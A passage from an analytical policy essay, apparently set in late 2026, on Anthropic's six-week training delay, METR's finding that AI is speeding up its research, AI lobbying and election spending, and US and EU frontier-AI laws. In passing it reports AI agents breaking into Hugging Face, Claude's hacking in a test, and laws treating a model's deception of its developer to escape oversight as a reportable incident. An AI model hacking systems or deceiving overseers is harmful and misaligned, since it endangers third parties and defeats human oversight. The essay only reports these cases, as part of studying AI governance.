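| OpenAI pauses training, August and September | Yes, in time | No known order | No | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Yes, a planned launch | No known order, but the fault would have hurt sales | No | Press reports |
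| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon, September | Unclear | Apparently | No | No known check |
| Meta delays Muse, disclosed in September | Unclear | Apparently | Unclear | No known check |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Yes, in time | Apparently | No incident of its own, by its account, but heavy public pressure | Embedded evaluators could check |

Mythos does best on these tests, and Anthropic restricted it well before going public. The November delay is the only case here in which a listed company without another large business gave up time against its competitors.

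### Why the rise in Anthropic's shares proves little

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement. One day's price change can't establish that investors reward restraint, but if they do, selling shares to the public might not weaken safety in the way Lambert's argument implies.

The previous close was $91.88, almost 18 percent below the opening price of $111.50 on 19 November, so some of the rise may have been a rebound. Someone who bought at that opening price was still losing money after the rise.

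A modest amount of buying can also move the share price a lot, because Anthropic's offering covered 980 million shares, about 5 percent of the company counting options and restricted shares. Index funds may be among the buyers, and they would buy regardless of what Anthropic did about safety.

The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. It added more than $200 billion to Anthropic's value, while six weeks of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate came to about $8 billion. If the delay caused the rise, investors would have to believe that a short delay had transformed the company's future. They may have been reacting to other news about Anthropic, or to something else in Amodei's essay, which also described staff moves and proposed a law that would bind Anthropic's competitors.

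Economists usually deal with this problem by estimating how a share moves with the rest of the market and attributing only the remainder to the news. If similar AI shares had risen by 10 percent that day, only about 6 percentage points would be left to explain. But 30 November was only Anthropic's seventh day of trading, too early to know how its shares normally move. Minute-by-minute prices would help, since a jump just after the essay appeared would suggest that the essay caused it. A delay announced on its own, on a day with little other news, would be a much better test.

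If investors did like the delay, it would be weaker evidence of the founders' norms, because restraint that makes a company more valuable costs its shareholders nothing. But it would support the reply that profit can pay for safety.

### Improving twice as fast as a year earlier

Two weeks before the listing, METR published a review of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

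Part of the evidence came from an index Anthropic uses to combine scores from many tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, which Anthropic's researchers use mainly as an assistant, but considered that number very uncertain.

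Even if the six-week delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace, or almost 1.8 times a normal year's. At METR's lowest estimate of the speed-up, they would bring about 60 weeks' worth. The actual loss from the delay is surely smaller than this assumes, because research goes on in the meantime. But doubling the speed also doubles the progress lost in each week of waiting, to about two weeks' worth at the old pace.

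METR's estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR gave little weight to an informal poll in which employees thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

Readers also have to take much of the review on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more for any given deletion.

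There are some reasons to trust METR. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has also criticised Anthropic, finding in a May review that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026).

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If she is right, Anthropic's remaining promises to delay may already apply, since version 3.0 of the policy limited them to models that could compress two years of progress into one. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own account of where it stood.

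Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, in the middle of METR's review. That is consistent with refusing to slow down alone, for the reasons in the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to pause. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it would lose to its rivals without it. Restraint in that research would therefore be especially costly. The 14-day wait restrains it only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model until they get the new one.

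### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, had raised the same problem on 19 October. The press had obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs had answered the critics. Calvin wrote on X that the answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter, and listed nine things that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei replied at length two days later.

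| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip team, has signed computing deals worth $500 billion, lets Claude "lead" 26% of AI development tasks and spends heavily on speeding up AI research | These are ordinary business and began before he called for a slower pace |
| It dropped its unilateral promise to slow down, and wrote a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models it uses internally | The company needed flexibility |
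| It told Congress that a misconfigured test explained Claude's hacking, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and drafted a bill that would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei answered with nine decisions from the past year that he considered good for safety and expensive for Anthropic. Three limited who could use its models or for what: the biology filter, the restricted release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, even those operating through other countries. Four were political positions. Anthropic had supported chip export controls and California's AI safety law, SB 53, and had clashed publicly with the US Department of War. Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block model releases. The other two were the company's long public reports on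 risk and a contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Only the first three count as costly restraint. The political positions may have been costly too, but a company can gain from a law that burdens its competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly and doesn't think any of them was a scheme.

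The biology filter may be the best example on the list. Its cost to Anthropic is ongoing, whereas the cost of withholding Mythos ended in June. Anyone can check it by asking several companies' models the same harmless research questions and counting the refusals. No public disaster had forced Anthropic to act, though Amodei says that its trials had produced worrying results and that it had blocked possible attempts to develop bioweapons.

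Amodei thinks his list far outweighs Calvin's, but that is hard to judge because the two lists cover different things. Calvin's first four items concern how fast Anthropic advances AI, and Amodei did not deny any of them. Anthropic could have made every sacrifice on Amodei's list and still have increased the danger by speeding up the whole field.

### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to that worry is the "race to the top", in which a careful company can get its competitors to adopt better practices. He explains in his November essay that this does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic competes for recruits and customers, and also publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy. He argues that this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

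Competitors have adopted similar practices, but Dubach points out that regulatory pressure on all of them could explain their similar safety frameworks. Embedded evaluators are a better example, because no law required them. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them on 12 September, and Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord recommended similar steps later that month. However, OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack and had its own reasons to invite outside evaluators.

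Some critics accept part of Amodei's argument. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) says Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that its commercial success gives it useful political influence. CA23 understands the strategy as racing to the most capable AI that Anthropic believes it can control, then using its lead for alignment research. But by then the lead may be less than a month. The day after the post, Amodei announced a delay of more than a month.

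In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted on the day of the listing, So8res (2026) makes a moral objection. Leaders of AI companies say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. So8res is unsure whether that justifies taking part, but argues that anyone who takes part has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary. By that standard, Amodei's calls for regulation and coordination matter more than Anthropic's own delays. The bill Anthropic circulated in October would also be a serious failure if, as Calvin claimed, it would have weakened state law.

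Other companies' behaviour during the six-week delay may help settle the argument. If a competitor postponed its own training to match Anthropic, and no incident explained the decision, that would be good evidence that a race to the top can lead companies to copy restraint as well as tests and reports. If competitors use the time to catch up, Anthropic will have a smaller lead to give up next time.

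## Whether lawmakers can still set separate rules for AI

If a law bound every AI company, Anthropic would not have to choose between being cautious and keeping its lead. By early December 2026, three American states had passed safety laws for the largest AI developers, and the European Union had gained the power to fine those developers, but Congress had passed no such law. If commercial success makes lawmakers treat AI as an ordinary industry, we would expect these rules to become weaker or harder to pass as the companies grow.

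### How growth could discourage lawmakers

A bigger industry can spend more on lobbyists and elections. Voters hold its shares in their retirement savings, government agencies come to rely on its products, and it employs most of the people who understand those products.

Voters' savings don't seem to be much of an obstacle to separate rules for AI yet. If index funds buy 30 percent of the shares in Anthropic's offering, their stake will be worth about $31 billion at the closing price on 30 November, or roughly $240 for each American household. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, is a better test, because it is worth about $6 trillion and almost every broad index fund holds it. It lost about $1 trillion of that in November after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,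 2026). The leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives still supported tighter limits on chip exports, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. They were concerned about China rather than AI safety, but they were willing to threaten the revenue of a company that millions of voters partly own.

Governments can also become attached to a company. President Donald Trump and his vice president pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back, and the board reinstated him eleven days after he resigned. But the same administration has restricted AI companies. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that the government intervened twice during the summer of 2026 to limit or delay access to new models, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI, because officials feared cyberattacks. Evidently the government didn't yet need those models so much that it was unwilling to delay its own access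 to them.

The concern that AI companies hold much of the expertise is harder to dismiss. When Illinois legislators proposed outside audits of AI developers, they first had to find out whether enough qualified auditors existed. The bill's House sponsor pointed to small specialist firms and the big accounting firms, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Legislators then clarified who could audit and what an audit should cover, partly to address concerns from Anthropic, which would itself be audited.

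### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays a Financial Times report. From July to September, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI another $1.53 million, according to filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

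Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI labs do. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), more than Anthropic spent in nine months. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly the same as in earlier years.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies' own figures total only $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae attributes to different accounting methods, but spending rose by either count.

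These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic's lobbying over nine months cost about 17 cents for every $1,000 of revenue, so it could easily spend ten times as much. The totals also don't show what the lobbyists wanted. Anthropic's filing covers subjects including children's online safety, chip exports and data centres' electricity bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the midterm elections that November don't support his claim.

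### Election money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

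Public First, which wants more AI regulation, says it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future, which resists it, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Much of Public First's money came from people in AI.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal rules |
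| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate proves little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in June although Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. His defeat also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given the group $25 million, cancelled a second donation of the same size.

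Both networks then mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge's late-October analysis of election records found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the AI super PACs' largest late bet was on a Republican senator in that state. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

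Money can still buy access, which matters more to a group that wants to block a law than to one that wants to pass it. A federal bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, so its opponents need to stop it at only one of those steps. In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a safety law for large AI developers, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill went no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in June with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

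### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious attempt at a state law for frontier models. The first draft would have required developers to assess the danger of a model before training it, and would have created a state office to review their safety certificates every year. It would also have let the state's attorney general act against a negligent company before anyone was hurt.

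California's SB-1047 went through eleven rounds of amendments. *SB-1047, ChatGPT and AI's Game of Thrones*, an online essay, attributes the removal of a proposed state office mainly to objections from Anthropic, which also helped to remove most of the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the matter and warned that companies might leave California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it focused on the largest models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

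Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after insisting on two changes. They removed the bill's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing mass harm and cut its maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would instead have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

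| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | SB 813, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for firms with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Developers who choose to apply |
| Testing | Assess the risk of mass harm before use or release | Follow a published safety framework and summarise risk assessments | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Set by the certifying body |
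| Outside audits | Yearly | None required | None required | Yearly from 2028 | Certifying body checks compliance |
| Power to stop a model | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk; developers must be able to shut models down | None | None | None | Loss of certification |
| Liability | Attorney general could sue, mainly after harm or an imminent threat | No new right for victims to sue | No new right for victims to sue | No new right for victims to sue | Defence against some injury claims |
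| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Loss of certification |

### More laws, smaller penalties

The three laws set much lower penalties than SB 1047 would have. If a company used $1 billion of computing to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused serious harm. That is a hundred times the maximum for a first violation under any of the three laws. The $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

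However, the newer laws can punish a company before an accident. Under the final SB 1047, the largest fines would have applied only once a violation had caused harm or was about to. Illinois can fine a developer for failing to report an incident or for publishing false statements about its safety framework. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*.

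The state rules for frontier models are weaker than SB 1047, the bill California rejected, but previously there were none. They have become stricter since 2025. California gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Illinois is also the first state to require yearly outside audits. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, when OpenAI and Anthropic were much larger than they had been during the fight over SB 1047. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that setting separate rules for AI gets steadily harder as companies grow.

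However, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, so a unanimous vote for it doesn't show that legislators would pass a law the main AI companies strongly opposed. TechNet, a trade group, did object to the bill's audits. Legislators kept the audits but postponed the law's main duties from 2027 to 2028, so no audits have taken place under it yet. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law will probably cover only a handful of developers for now.

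Most of these duties also resemble what the companies already did. They published safety frameworks before any state required them, and each company still writes its own. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 as evidence that a company can submit one document to satisfy the law and use another to make its real decisions.

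States can also weaken their own AI rules, as Colorado did. Its 2024 AI Act covered automated decisions about things like jobs and loans, rather than frontier models. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the replacement removed many of the law's safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

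### Europe's fines and delays

The European Union has stronger powers than any American state. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

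For a company with $68 billion of yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, nearly 700 times the highest fine in Illinois. The Commission can also withdraw models, a power that SB 1047's successors lack. But these are the most the Commission can do, and it has had these powers for only a few months.

At the same time, the EU delayed other parts of the Act. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Pressure to keep European industry competitive contributed to the delay, which fits the argument that lawmakers soften rules for an economically important technology. But the delay helps the many businesses that use AI, while the powers over frontier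 models started on time. If European politicians had come to see frontier AI as an ordinary industry, they would probably have postponed those powers first.

### Attempts to override the states

In the United States, the main threat to state AI laws has been preemption, in which federal law overrides them. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from their budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

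Companies reasonably object to fifty different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade association CCIA, argues that conflicting requirements hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The three frontier laws, however, are so similar that a company could comply with all of them by following the strictest.

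Congress could instead set a national standard for companies and, in exchange, override state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the Illinois law.

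On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterms, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum for states rather than a maximum. For example, if the federal law required yearly audits, a state could still require them every six months, which the July version would not have allowed. Her revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

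### The White House accord and the new Congress

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, supervision by their boards and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding". No court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. The accord may have been an easy way to avoid a law. It may also make a law easier to pass, because six companies have now said publicly that they can accept outside audits.

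Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House, where 218 is a majority, and 56 in the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Two thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's report of the same poll. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will be among the new members of the House.

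A frontier AI law would still need Republican votes. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have. Trump's administration has publicly resisted anything like a licensing agency for AI, although Axios reports that officials privately accept some regulation.

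The outgoing Congress, which sits until January, had passed no safety law for frontier AI by 2 December. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to draft bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Negotiators were also trying to add chip export limits to the annual defence bill, and committees had called Huang to testify. Internal disputes may slow the new Congress, since incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel that would take over some of their work.

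### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both published proposals on November 30. Amodei wants a law with five elements, described in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

1. Companies would assess a powerful model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
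2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block an unsafe one.
3. Every company would host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.
5. Companies could train or deploy more capable models only after meeting matching safety standards.

Amodei would let states go further in most areas and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. His proposal is much stricter than SB 1047, which had no waiting period and did not give the government power to approve training. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that critics said would override parts of state law. The criticism and the election both came between the draft and his proposal, so either could have influenced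 his position.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman suggest limits on how intelligent AI may become compared with people. They would set a series of capability thresholds, and anyone who wanted to pass one would first have to prove that their safeguards were adequate. The main measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

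OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between companies, while Amodei's relies on law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products could break antitrust law, so OpenAI's plan may need the government's help anyway. OpenAI has been lobbying for antitrust protection when competitors share information.

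Some politicians think neither plan goes far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. On the right, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. But the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the Democratic victories and public worry had made a safety law more likely.

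### Who gains from strict rules?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. On this view, a large company asks for expensive rules because it can afford them and its smaller competitors can't. For example, compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for a start-up with $50 million.

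*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary from Hot Air, makes a cruder version of the charge, arguing that the auditors and evaluators in Amodei's plan would come from a movement that Anthropic, its investors and its founders' friends fund and control. This is exaggerated, since a statute could let the government choose the evaluators and bar anyone with a financial tie. But the underlying worry is fair, because relatively few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for or with the companies that build them.

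The state laws address the point about small competitors fairly well, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up in the example would be exempt from most of them. Amodei's waiting period would also bind Anthropic, which says Claude already leads about a quarter of its research work. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to support remaining liable in court.

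Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it, so Sacks's charge covers only part of the problem. Anthropic's requests made SB 1047 less strict, and the trade groups that want preemption would benefit if it removed state duties without putting much in their place. Legislators may find it more useful to check each clause than to guess at a company's motives. An exemption for small firms and independent funding for auditors would protect competition whether or not Anthropic is sincere.

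### Did the incidents of 2026 reopen the window?

Three states passed their AI laws before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain those laws. California and New York passed theirs the previous year, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 less than a week before the attack. Obernolte and Trahan had also released their federal draft by then, in June.

The attack may explain more of what happened afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The White House accord came two months after the attack, and Trahan's revised bill and the new House caucus both focus on incidents. These developments fit Kingdon's account of a policy window, in which a crisis helps proposals that experts and legislators have already prepared.

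But Trahan moved to a floor four months after the attack and about two weeks after the election, so the election looks like the more immediate cause. Voters had reasons besides the attack to be angry with AI companies. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that several Democrats campaigned against the facilities and won. People also feared for their jobs. Polls could help to separate these causes by comparing places with and without planned data centres. If worry about AI rose just as much where nobody planned to build one, the cyberattacks or the fear of losing jobs would be more plausible causes.

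Commercial growth produced the data centres, so it helped create the demand for regulation. The companies' unusual structures seem to have mattered much less. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when its nonprofit still fully controlled it, and supported SB 315 in 2026, after it had restructured and begun selling advertisements. SB 315 was a milder bill, so OpenAI may not have become more willing to accept strict rules. A better test will come if Congress considers a power to block models, which OpenAI's own proposal leaves out. Illinois legislators will also have all of 2027 to weaken or delay the state's audit requirement before any company has to undergo an audit.
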